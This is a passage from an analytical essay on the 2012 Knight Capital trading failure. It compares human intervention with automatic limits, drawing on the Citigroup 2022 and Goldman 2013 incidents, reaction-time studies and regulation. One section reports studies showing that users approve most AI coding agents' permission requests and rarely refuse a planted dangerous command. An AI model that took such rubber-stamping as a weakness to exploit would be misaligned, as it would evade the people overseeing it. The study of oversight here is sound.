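*Preventing Crashes*, by Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, places some of the responsibility on regulation. Clearfield is a former derivatives trader, Tilcsik a management scholar and Berman a former air accident investigator. Drawing on Perrow's theory, they argue that firms treat enforcement orders as punishments and correct the listed failings without rethinking the safety of their systems. They also argue that fear of enforcement gives market makers, who must keep quoting prices, another reason not to stop when they suspect a malfunction. There is no evidence that anyone at Knight had enforcement in mind on 1 August.

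They recommend copying aviation, where employees can report their own errors with some protection from sanctions and an independent board investigates accidents without punishing anyone. Such a board can also examine the regulator's role. In Knight's case, the SEC had approved the programme whose launch set off the fault, and it then wrote the main official account of what went wrong. Independent investigators would also have had good reason to ask the technicians what they saw that morning and why they chose the rollback.

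## Does a human in the loop help when machines act this fast?

Clearer instructions and better screens would have helped Knight's staff, but the staff would still have been slower than the router. How much this matters depends on the person's role. The machine has to wait for a person in the loop, who approves each action, but it can do damage before a person on the loop steps in.

### Approving each trade

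Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 New Zealand adults to press a mouse button as quickly as possible each time a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Each participant saw 120 bull's-eyes in about four minutes. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted equipment delays. Even in so short a test, participants gave no valid response to about 3 percent of the bull's-eyes.

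Knight made about 1,500 trades a second, or roughly 340 in the time a person takes to press a button after seeing a flash. Approving a trade takes longer because it also requires a decision. At two seconds per trade, one person would have needed about 93 days without a break to review all 4 million trades, and keeping up with the router would have taken about 3,000 people working at once.

Even 3,000 people would probably have approved the trades, because each child order looked normal on its own. One person could have checked the 212 customer orders behind the trades before the market opened, but those orders were genuine and had nothing wrong with them. Human approval could have helped most during the software installation, which people carried out over several days. The second technician whom the SEC wanted would have been a human in the loop at that stage.

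### A trader who had time to refuse

A trading error in London on 2 May 2022 is a good test of whether human approval works when speed is not the obstacle. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated it and fined Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London trading firm, a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the events almost minute by minute, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds detail about the firm's controls.

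A Citigroup trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader did check the size before going on. The field they looked at should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price, but a data feed was down that morning and the system used a price of minus 1. The field therefore showed minus 58,000,000, which matched the number the trader had in mind. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

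At 08:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling down. A final box showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

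Nobody could reasonably have read the list, which would have taken about 24 minutes at two seconds a line. Missing the error in the final box is harder to excuse, because the total it displayed was about 3,400 times too large. The FCA did not report what the trader was thinking, but a likely explanation is that people treat the last confirmation as a formality when they have just checked an order and found the expected number.

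| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system, because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the cancellation | $1.4 billion |

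The trader could override 646 of the warnings, and these stopped none of the order. The other 65 could not be overridden and stopped $248 billion of it. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes.

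Knight's staff could not have approved trades at the router's pace, but the Citigroup trader could have taken as long as they liked. Approval still failed at Citigroup because the system presented the decision badly and the one figure the trader relied on happened to be consistent with the mistake.

### When approval becomes a habit

One trader's error cannot show how often people approve things they should refuse. Some of the best recent figures come from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands for developers, often asking permission first. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. But the same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. People evidently do refuse things when they are asked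 about the purpose of the work rather than about one command among dozens.

The company also ran an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5 percent refused after they had answered 50 or more requests.

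These testers had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most manual approval with an automatic check. The 13.6 percent may therefore understate how careful people are with their own systems. The decline over the session is more informative because the testers' incentives did not change. However, those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

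Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the others the share was 67 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to approve without a close look (70 percent against 43 percent). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample was not representative.

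The reason people approve so readily is less certain. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Hospital staff who have heard thousands of harmless alarms may be in a similar position.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study by Anthropic, found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to over 40 percent by a user's 750th session. The share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent also rose, from 5 to about 9 percent. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something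 goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the rest at the start.

*SWE-chat* (2026) provides an independent check using real coding sessions from public software projects. Users interrupted the same agent in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns but objected to or corrected its work after about 46 percent of their prompts, so most of this supervision happened after the agent had finished.

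People can correct a machine's mistakes afterwards if the mistakes can be undone and the machine stops often enough. The median turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions were irreversible. Knight's router did not pause, and nearly all its trades were final because the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

### The hardest task with the least practice

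Factory workers and pilots went from operating machines to watching them long before people who work with software did. The best-known analysis of how this change affects people is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It mainly covers industrial plants that run continuously, with some examples from the cockpit.

She argues that designers regard human operators as unreliable and replace them wherever possible. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they get little support in doing them. The two most important tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

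Operators need skill to take over from a machine, and that skill fades without use. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average. Knowledge of how the system works fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Operators in Bainbridge's time had often run their plants by hand before automation, and she worried that later generations would lack that experience.

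An operator taking over also needs to know what the system is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. Someone who has to act at once must rely on minimal information.

A small accident at Citigroup in May 2018, described by the PRA, illustrates the danger. A client wanted to move a holding, so the firm had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its size limit. The desk that monitored such problems saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, to the closing auction. It did not see the rejected sale until the auction had ended. The lone purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Knight's rollback was a similar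 mistake on a far larger scale, because people there also responded reasonably to the part of the problem they could see.

#### Monitoring for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge thought it was impossible for a person to do the monitoring well, even though it looks like the easier of the two tasks. She cited N. H. Mackworth's 1950 laboratory studies, which established that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator is also supposed to check a machine that the firm installed because it makes decisions faster and better than a person. The operator cannot follow those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable.

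Senior staff at Knight could judge the overall result because they could see that the positions were wrong. The timing was also lucky, since the fault began at the opening bell, when people were already watching their screens. The half-hour limit on attention would have mattered more if the router had failed on a quiet afternoon.

Citigroup's monitoring teams did worse. The desk that normally watched the bank's own orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 08:48, eight minutes before the mistaken order, to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. Within six seconds the covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. When share prices fell, its staff telephoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why, but did not at first connect the fall with their own firm. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 notices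 of suspended orders. The team emailed about the problem at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later, having had no reply.

The FCA treated these as failures of organisation, and the late handover and the filter support that view. The failures also fit the problem of attention, because the covering desk had a different main job and the alerts concerned a kind of order it did not usually watch.

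#### What the operator is for

Bainbridge recommended different responses depending on how fast a failure develops. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. A manual shutdown is acceptable if the process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time by using responses practised so often that they require no thought, but this takes regular training on a realistic simulator. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response.

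Nothing in the public record suggests that Knight's staff had rehearsed a shutdown of SMARS, and the SEC found no procedure for them to rehearse. They were left with the hardest task, diagnosing a function that nobody had used for nine years. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. SMARS probably belonged in this group, since its staff had little reason to expect a failure of this kind.

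*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her idea to the remedies for human error. It argues that variation in human behaviour is indispensable, because few training programmes, procedures or automated systems would work if people did not adapt them to the situation. Engineers who design for people tend to treat this variation as a weakness that those remedies should remove. The events in London and New York give the argument some support. The Citigroup trader found the error by looking at a separate risk screen, and exchange officials telephoned Knight when their automatic halts did not apply. But people at Knight were also improvising when they mistakenly rolled back the router, so adaptability helps most when a bad guess does little harm.

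### How long people take to retake control

Researchers have measured human takeovers from automation most thoroughly in cars. A car with conditional automation drives itself until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, then asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

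An earlier analysis of 520 cases, which the review summarises, found an average of 2.72 seconds. But the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the driver, the traffic and what the driver had been doing. Some drivers need far longer than the average, so a system that allows only the average time will not give its slowest users enough.

A driver who has started to steer may not yet have control of the car. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured both stages in 540 simulator takeovers. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, about seven seconds in all. The second stage took up to 21.2 seconds.

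*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* tested two real cars in situations where they drifted out of their lane. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on the request would usually still have been reacting when the car crossed the line. Liang and colleagues found that extra time improves the outcome up to a point, but drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

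Taking back control of a car is easier than stopping a trading firm's systems. A driver has one machine to manage, can see the road and has practised the movements for years. Knight's staff had many systems, a screen that lagged and no agreed response. The seven seconds in the simulator are therefore close to the best anyone could expect of a prepared trading desk, and it would be unfair to expect an unprepared one to match them.

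### Two seconds, 24 seconds or 45 minutes

The strongest case against human intervention in trading appears in a September 2012 letter to the SEC, written for its public discussion of market technology. Its author argued that speed had changed the nature of the risk and that people would never be quick enough. Firms could by then routinely send 10,000 orders a second, against perhaps 100 a decade earlier. Every trading firm that had discussed its controls with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago had a kill switch, but most were manual. A person needs at least two seconds to understand a problem and react, and in that time a firm can send tens of thousands of orders. The trading firm Infinium reportedly needed 24 seconds to stop a runaway algorithm.

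The table converts the sceptic's delays into money at Knight's average pace. This is only a rough approximation, because it treats the trades, the unwanted positions and the eventual loss as growing at a constant rate over 45 minutes.

| Time before the orders stop | Trades | Gross position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 seconds (a simple reaction) | 340 | $0.6 million | $39,000 |
| 2 seconds (the sceptic's minimum) | 3,000 | $4.9 million | $340,000 |
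| 7 seconds (an average takeover in the driving simulator) | 10,000 | $17 million | $1.2 million |
| 24 seconds (Infinium) | 36,000 | $59 million | $4.1 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million | $10 million |
| 45 minutes (Knight) | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $458 million |

A person could not have prevented the accident. The position would have passed the firm's own $2 million limit in under a second, so only an automatic check could have enforced it.

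The figures don't support the larger claim that people are too slow to be useful. A stop after 24 seconds, the delay the author offered as evidence of failure, would have cost Knight less than one percent of what it lost. Knight's failure lasted 45 minutes, but that doesn't support the claim either, because people at the firm and the exchange had noticed the problem within about five.

Professionals expected a response time between the sceptic's two seconds and Knight's 45 minutes. Many traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that staff could understandably have missed the problem for the first minute or so, given how fast the orders were going out, but that after that it was visible to everyone. David Lauer, the former high-speed trader, called a minute or two "an eternity" on these time scales. At Knight, a minute or two would have cost $10 million to $20 million, which the firm could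 have absorbed.

The Citigroup trader also stopped an order by hand. At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk screen, expecting the bank to hold a long position of about $1.1 billion, and saw a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 09:10:30. By then the mistaken sales had run for almost 14 minutes, about ten of them before the trader noticed the problem.

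Ten minutes is a slow response, and the damage stayed limited partly because the selling was slow too. The algorithm that handled the basket, unlike Knight's router, was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. Automatic controls also suspended most of the orders. When the trader cancelled, the firm had sold less than one percent of the $189 billion that had reached the algorithm.

Slowing machines down is therefore one way to make human supervision useful. The letter to the SEC proposed a version of this, in which every order would remain in the market for at least 50 or 100 milliseconds. That delay would help automatic checks, but it is less than half of a simple human reaction time. People need at least seconds, and preferably minutes.

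The time available to a person is roughly the loss a firm can bear divided by the rate at which it loses money:

time available = bearable loss ÷ loss per minute

A firm that can bear to lose $50 million would have five minutes to respond at Knight's rate of loss, about $10 million a minute. That is enough for a prepared person with a kill switch. At Citigroup's rate, about $3.5 million a minute, the firm would have 14 minutes. If it lost money a hundred times as fast as Knight, it would have about three seconds, roughly the average time a driver takes to touch the wheel. For failures that fast, Bainbridge wrote, the automatic response has to be reliable whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

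## Have automatic limits done better than human reaction?

The SEC's market access rule had required US brokers to have automatic protection against failures this fast since July 2011, a year before Knight's router broke. Knight's case is a poor test of automatic limits, because the firm had not connected the important ones to its orders. A failure at the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2013 is a better test. Automatic blocks stopped a stream of mistaken orders, but an employee then lifted the blocks.

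### What the rule required and what Knight lacked

The rule requires a capital check on the whole firm's exposure and an error check on its orders. In the Knight case, the SEC said the error check applies to single orders and to orders sent "over a short period of time". Knight's fault was of the second kind, because each child order from Power Peg looked normal and only a running total could have exposed the mistake.

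The natural place for a running total was SMARS, where the SEC found that Knight should have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a check cannot simply count the shares sent, because a router that finds no seller at one venue will properly try the same shares at another. It has to count the shares that have traded and the shares still on offer. If a customer wants Q shares, E of them have traded and O are on offer at some venue, the router may send a child order for n more shares only if

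E + O + n ≤ Q

In the earlier example, the customer wants 500 shares and five child orders of 100 have filled, so E is 500 and O is zero. The check would block a sixth child order because it would bring the total to 600. Power Peg's own share counter did almost the same job until Knight moved it in 2005. A separate check at the exit from SMARS would have kept working after that change. Knight's order handling system already held the information necessary for such a check.

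The SEC also faulted Knight for not linking the 33 Account, where the surplus trades collected, to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. The account passed its $2 million limit in about a second. If that had automatically cut SMARS off from the market, Knight would have lost roughly $140,000, assuming the loss grew in proportion to the position.

Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that had not yet filled. A group with a $10 million limit, $9 million of shares and $5 million of open buy orders would appear to be within its limit, but would be $4 million over it if the orders filled.

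A firm-wide threshold would have triggered later than the limit on the 33 Account, because it has to be much higher. The table compares several ways of stopping the orders, assuming Knight's average pace and a constant rate of loss. Its two firm-wide thresholds, the firm's cash and its equity on 30 June 2012, are examples that Knight never set as limits.

| What stops the orders | Time | Gross position | Loss |
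|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS | Immediately | No surplus | None |
| The 33 Account's limit | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| Threshold equal to Knight's cash | 2.5 minutes | $365 million | $25 million |
| A person with a kill switch, at the exchange's first call | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| Threshold equal to Knight's equity | 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $103 million |

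The table ignores the ordinary positions that Knight already held, which would have used up part of either threshold and triggered the stop sooner. Even so, an automatic limit can be slower than a person. On these figures, any firm-wide threshold that left room for more than $740 million of new positions would have stopped the orders later than somebody who acted on the exchange's first call. Knight could not have set the threshold very low, because a large market maker holds large positions on an ordinary day.

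A limit also depends on how promptly the firm counts its positions. PMON's count ran late on 1 August. If a control had relied on a count one minute behind, the 33 Account's $2 million limit would have taken effect only when the position had reached about $150 million.

### Why the price limits did not help

The 9.5 percent price cap in SMARS did not apply to the 212 orders behind the loss, because they were meant for the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would have helped only modestly. SMARS measured the cap from the best quote when it received the customer's order, so with a stock offered at $20.00, Power Peg could have kept buying up to $21.90. The stocks in which Knight built large positions moved by about four percent on average, well inside the cap. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight did most of the trading, and the cap would probably have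 stopped those orders eventually.

The exchanges' single-stock circuit breakers did not operate in the first 15 minutes of trading, when Knight's positions were already growing by about $150 million a minute. According to a regulatory filing reproduced by Justia (2013), they paused trading in a stock for five minutes after a trade outside a set percentage range. After 9:45 they could have paused the worst-affected stocks, but a pause would not have repaired the router, which would presumably have resumed its orders afterward.

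Other circuit breakers halt the whole market after a severe fall in prices. Knight's orders were unlikely to trigger them because the firm was buying 80 stocks and selling 74 others in nearly equal amounts, so the effects on a broad index would largely have cancelled out.

The exchanges have since replaced the single-stock breakers with a system called limit up-limit down, which sets a band around each stock's recent price. NYSE's *Trading Hours* page shows it in force from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., so it covers the first 15 minutes of trading, which the old breakers left out. The new system still depends on price, so a firm that buys a great deal of a heavily traded stock can lose money for a long time if the price stays inside the band.

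### How common the gaps were in 2012

Knight was not unusual in having weak controls on some of its systems. For *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 brokers, trading firms, exchanges, clearing houses and technology suppliers. Two of the four clearing brokers, which are financially responsible for their customers' trades, reported at least one out-of-control algorithm, as did two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, and every exchange. Each group was small, so the proportions are rough, but the researchers had expected fewer cases. They found no clear pattern in the causes.

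Speed was one reason for the gaps. A check before a trade delays the order slightly, and a competitor's order may arrive first. For this reason, most of the interviewed firms that had built their own trading systems applied fewer checks to some strategies than to others. The SEC did not say whether Knight left SMARS without controls for the same reason.

Some brokers made no checks of their own and relied on the exchange's, which might not stop every mistaken order. One exchange could detect a runaway algorithm that moved the price a lot, but not one that slowly built up a position. Each exchange also saw only the trades on its own market. Some exchanges reported completed trades to firms almost immediately, but others did so hours later or at the end of the day, which is too late for a position limit to work.

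Repairs could also go wrong. One trading firm added pre-trade checks after a runaway algorithm, then had a second runaway algorithm because somebody had introduced a new bug while fixing the first.

The Chicago Fed listed four controls that might have contained Knight's loss: a cap on the number of orders sent in a given time, a kill switch, a limit on the position a firm can take in a day, and a limit on the money it can lose. The cap on orders best suited the fault on 1 August, particularly if Knight had applied it to each customer order separately. The faulty orders led to nearly 19,000 trades each on average, and no small retail order needs nearly that many.

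A limit on losses might have reacted late. In the earlier example, a firm pushes a stock up to $20.80 and pays $20.40 on average, so its books show a profit of 40 cents a share until it stops buying and the price falls back. Some of Knight's losses would have shown up sooner, such as those from buying and selling the same stock, but a stop triggered by losses could have come after the period when it would have helped most.

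### The argument over kill switches

Kill switches took up much of the SEC's public discussion of market technology in October 2012. Most of the technology specialists from brokers and exchanges supported them but worried about false triggers. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012) quotes Anna Ewing, chief information officer of the exchange company Nasdaq OMX, who warned against treating the switch as an easy fix because the problem was layered and complex. Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the retail broker TD Ameritrade, thought market makers and exchanges should in some cases have a "human discussion" with a firm whose trading looked odd. He thought an automatic switch that cut off his firm would destabilise the market it was meant to protect.

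Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, was more willing to accept a crude tool. According to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, she questioned whether switches with changing thresholds would add complexity and asked whether a "blunter but simpler" one might be better. The panellists agreed that simplicity was important, but they still wanted several layers and thresholds, and time for a firm to explain itself before the switch operated. When somebody described the decision to stop as a commercial matter for each firm, Schapiro disagreed, because the integrity of the whole market was at stake.

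Steinberg's concern is reasonable for a firm like his. An exchange that cuts off a market maker by mistake mostly hurts that firm, while cutting off a retail broker also leaves its customers unable to sell. The earlier stopping rule weighed the expected loss against the harm from a stop, but it counted only harm to the firm itself, so it understates the harm of needless stops.

On 1 August, people at Knight and the NYSE discussed the problem while Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. An exchange could prevent most of the losses during such a discussion by blocking the firm's new orders first, at least where the firm trades mainly on its own account.

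Knight's case also supports Schapiro's worry about complexity. Every threshold that varies by time of day, order type or customer adds a setting that someone can get wrong. Knight's price cap made an exception for opening orders, and the fault happened to fall within that exception. But a single threshold for a firm as large as Knight would have to be high enough for its busiest legitimate day, and might then miss a smaller fault.

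#### What exchanges and regulators adopted

Speakers at the discussion proposed building the switch into the exchanges. Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* describes a design that would halt a broker's trading on an exchange when its volume passed a preset threshold. An industry group of brokers, investors and self-regulatory organisations had recommended this and other measures in a letter to the SEC on 28 September. Unlike the circuit breakers, this switch responds to volume, which was the first sign the NYSE noticed on 1 August.

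The NYSE now gives firms automatic controls, including limits on the rate of orders, on duplicate orders, and on a firm's total exposure from completed trades and waiting orders combined. Knight's own position limits did not use this combined total. The kill switch can cancel a firm's waiting orders and block new ones. Cancelling alone would have done little against Knight's fault, because Power Peg would have kept sending orders.

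The exchange describes these controls as a supplement to a firm's own monitoring, for which the firm remains responsible. The controls cover only the NYSE's markets, while SMARS was sending orders to several trading centres. A firm that relied on exchange controls alone would need to set and trigger them at every venue it used, and no single exchange could calculate the firm's total position.

Knight's $12 million penalty was only about 2.6 percent of what the accident had already cost, so the outside consultant's review was probably the more important part of the settlement. Knight had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agree on an alternative, and could not dismiss the consultant without SEC staff approval. The consultant then had to certify that the new controls were reasonably designed and review them again within 180 days.

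In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which sets technology standards for exchanges, some other trading venues and clearing houses. It does not cover an ordinary broker's order router, so a system like SMARS remains subject mainly to the market access rule. The European Union's technical standards for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, put more detailed duties on trading firms themselves. Firms must test their algorithms, monitor them in real time with automatic alerts, and have a kill function that can cancel all their unfilled orders at once. The United Kingdom kept these standards after leaving the EU.

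### Goldman Sachs in August 2013

The most useful test of automatic limits came on 20 August 2013, a year after Knight's loss. Goldman Sachs traded options, contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. Goldman's own contingent orders were supposed to stay in an internal matching system until a suitable customer order arrived. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a summary of the settlement, explains that only a matched pair was meant to go to an exchange.

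The day before, Goldman had switched to new software with a configuration error. According to the SEC (2015), the error turned contingent orders into live ones and gave them all a price of $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to the options exchanges in less than an hour. About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening. Like Knight, Goldman settled without admitting or denying the findings.

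Goldman had an automatic control for this kind of failure. Electronic circuit breakers shut off outgoing options messages whenever their rate passed a certain level, and they did so on 20 August. SEC Actions reports that staff repeatedly lifted these blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, and each time more mistaken orders could go out.

The employee worked in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that nobody had told the unit about the software change, and the employee lifted the blocks without authorization from the options traders. According to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), he believed he had the authority, and nobody objected. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on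 the blocks and that the staff responsible did not fully understand it. Someone unaware of the new software could easily have taken the blocks for a nuisance on a busy morning, although the public accounts do not explain his reasoning.

Goldman's staff had time to respond before the market opened, as Knight's staff did between the first warning email and 9:30. The orders went out at an average of at least four a second, which is slow for automated trading, and most of the mistaken ones were waiting on the exchanges before any of them traded. Staff stopped creating new orders and began cancelling the old ones before the opening. A control had already acted, but one person's intervention still made matters worse.

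A price check could have caught Goldman's $1 orders automatically. Goldman used much wider price limits before the market opened than during regular trading, and the SEC concluded that the regular limits would have intercepted thousands of the orders. Knight's price cap also had a gap before the open. Firms have a reason to loosen their limits then because opening prices are less certain, but software changes also tend to take effect in the morning.

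Goldman could have lost $500 million, slightly more than Knight did. It lost about $38 million because the exchanges later cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules for clearly erroneous trades. An order priced at $1 is plainly a mistake when the option is worth far more. Knight got that relief in only six stocks, because most of its trades took place near the going price and were wrong only in number.

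The SEC also found a weakness in Goldman's capital check, though it said this had not contributed to the incident. Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders once that use passed the threshold. For several months, it left some business units out of the calculation. At Knight's average pace, a fault that began just after one calculation would have added about $4.4 billion of unwanted positions before the next. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty.

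Firms may need to let people lift blocks that stop legitimate business, but the Goldman case shows that the procedure for lifting a block is part of the control. Goldman could have required approval from the trading desk that had changed the software, where somebody was more likely to recognise what was happening. The procedure for overriding warnings matters in the same way. In 2022 a Citigroup trader in London overrode the warnings on a mistaken order, and only the blocks that nobody could override stopped any of it.

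### What supervisors have found since

Enforcement cases are a biased sample of how automatic limits perform. When a limit blocks a mistaken order, there is no loss for a regulator to investigate, so the public record mostly covers limits that were missing, badly set or switched off. Nobody has published a count of the errors that pre-trade limits stop, and the nearest substitute is supervisors' reviews of ordinary firms.

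The UK regulator's latest review is fairly favourable. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money, and judged that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them on an internal server, so that an order in breach could not leave the firm. Knight had no adequate control at this stage. The firms also introduced new algorithms slowly, and some sent small pilot trades first and examined the results closely.

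The weaknesses were in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the limits worked. Some firms had unclear or outdated procedures for testing and installing algorithms, and some simulated too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its reply to a freedom of information request, that it had required formal attestations from two of the ten firms to make sure they made the necessary improvements.

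The review relied on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. These are good evidence that the controls existed, but weaker evidence that they would work in an emergency. Knight's compliance staff had also listed controls and confirmed that each one worked. The sample did not include banks like Citigroup.

Supervision in the EU has been less uniform. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes a joint exercise in 2024 in which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls. The exercise followed the 2022 Nordic flash crash, which the mistaken Citigroup order had set off. In February 2026, about eight years after the rules took effect, a briefing announced by ESMA (2026) gave national regulators clearer expectations for areas where their practices had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing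 and the use of outside suppliers.

The evidence from the United States is less reassuring than the UK review. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, published its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) in December 2025, more than 13 years after Knight's loss. Several of FINRA's examination findings on the market access rule resemble the failings at Knight and Goldman.

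| Failing reported by FINRA | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Leaving some types of order out of the error checks | Knight's price cap did not cover orders for the opening auction |
| Setting limits at unreasonable levels | Goldman's price limits were too wide before the opening |
| Relying on separate controls without considering the total | Knight's position limits did not add up to a firm-wide threshold |
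| Changing capital limits during the day without approval or a record | Goldman's staff lifted blocks under a policy they did not fully understand |
| Failing to document the annual review | Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete |

FINRA did not report how many firms had each failing, so its list does not show whether the failings have become less common. It does show that some brokers still lack controls that the SEC has required since 2011. The paperwork failings also matter. Knight did not add the desk behind its 2011 test-data loss to the description of its controls until July 2012, nearly a year after the deadline, and its reviewers spent much of their time correcting that document before they could evaluate anything.

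Much of FINRA's advice covers how staff override or change automatic limits. Where staff can release a blocked order, FINRA recommends written steps for the decision, a recorded reason and a separate review by a supervisor. Where a firm raises a limit during the day, FINRA recommends a process that returns the limit to its original value. These practices would have addressed Goldman's failure more directly than another automatic check.

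Other recommendations would have helped Knight. FINRA advises brokers to apply their controls to all orders in all trading sessions, and to compare the price of successive child orders with the price when the first was sent, to see how far the firm is moving the market. It also advises them to test whether their hard blocks trigger and whether the settings would prevent mistaken orders in different scenarios. Knight's reviewers never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so they had no such scenario to test.
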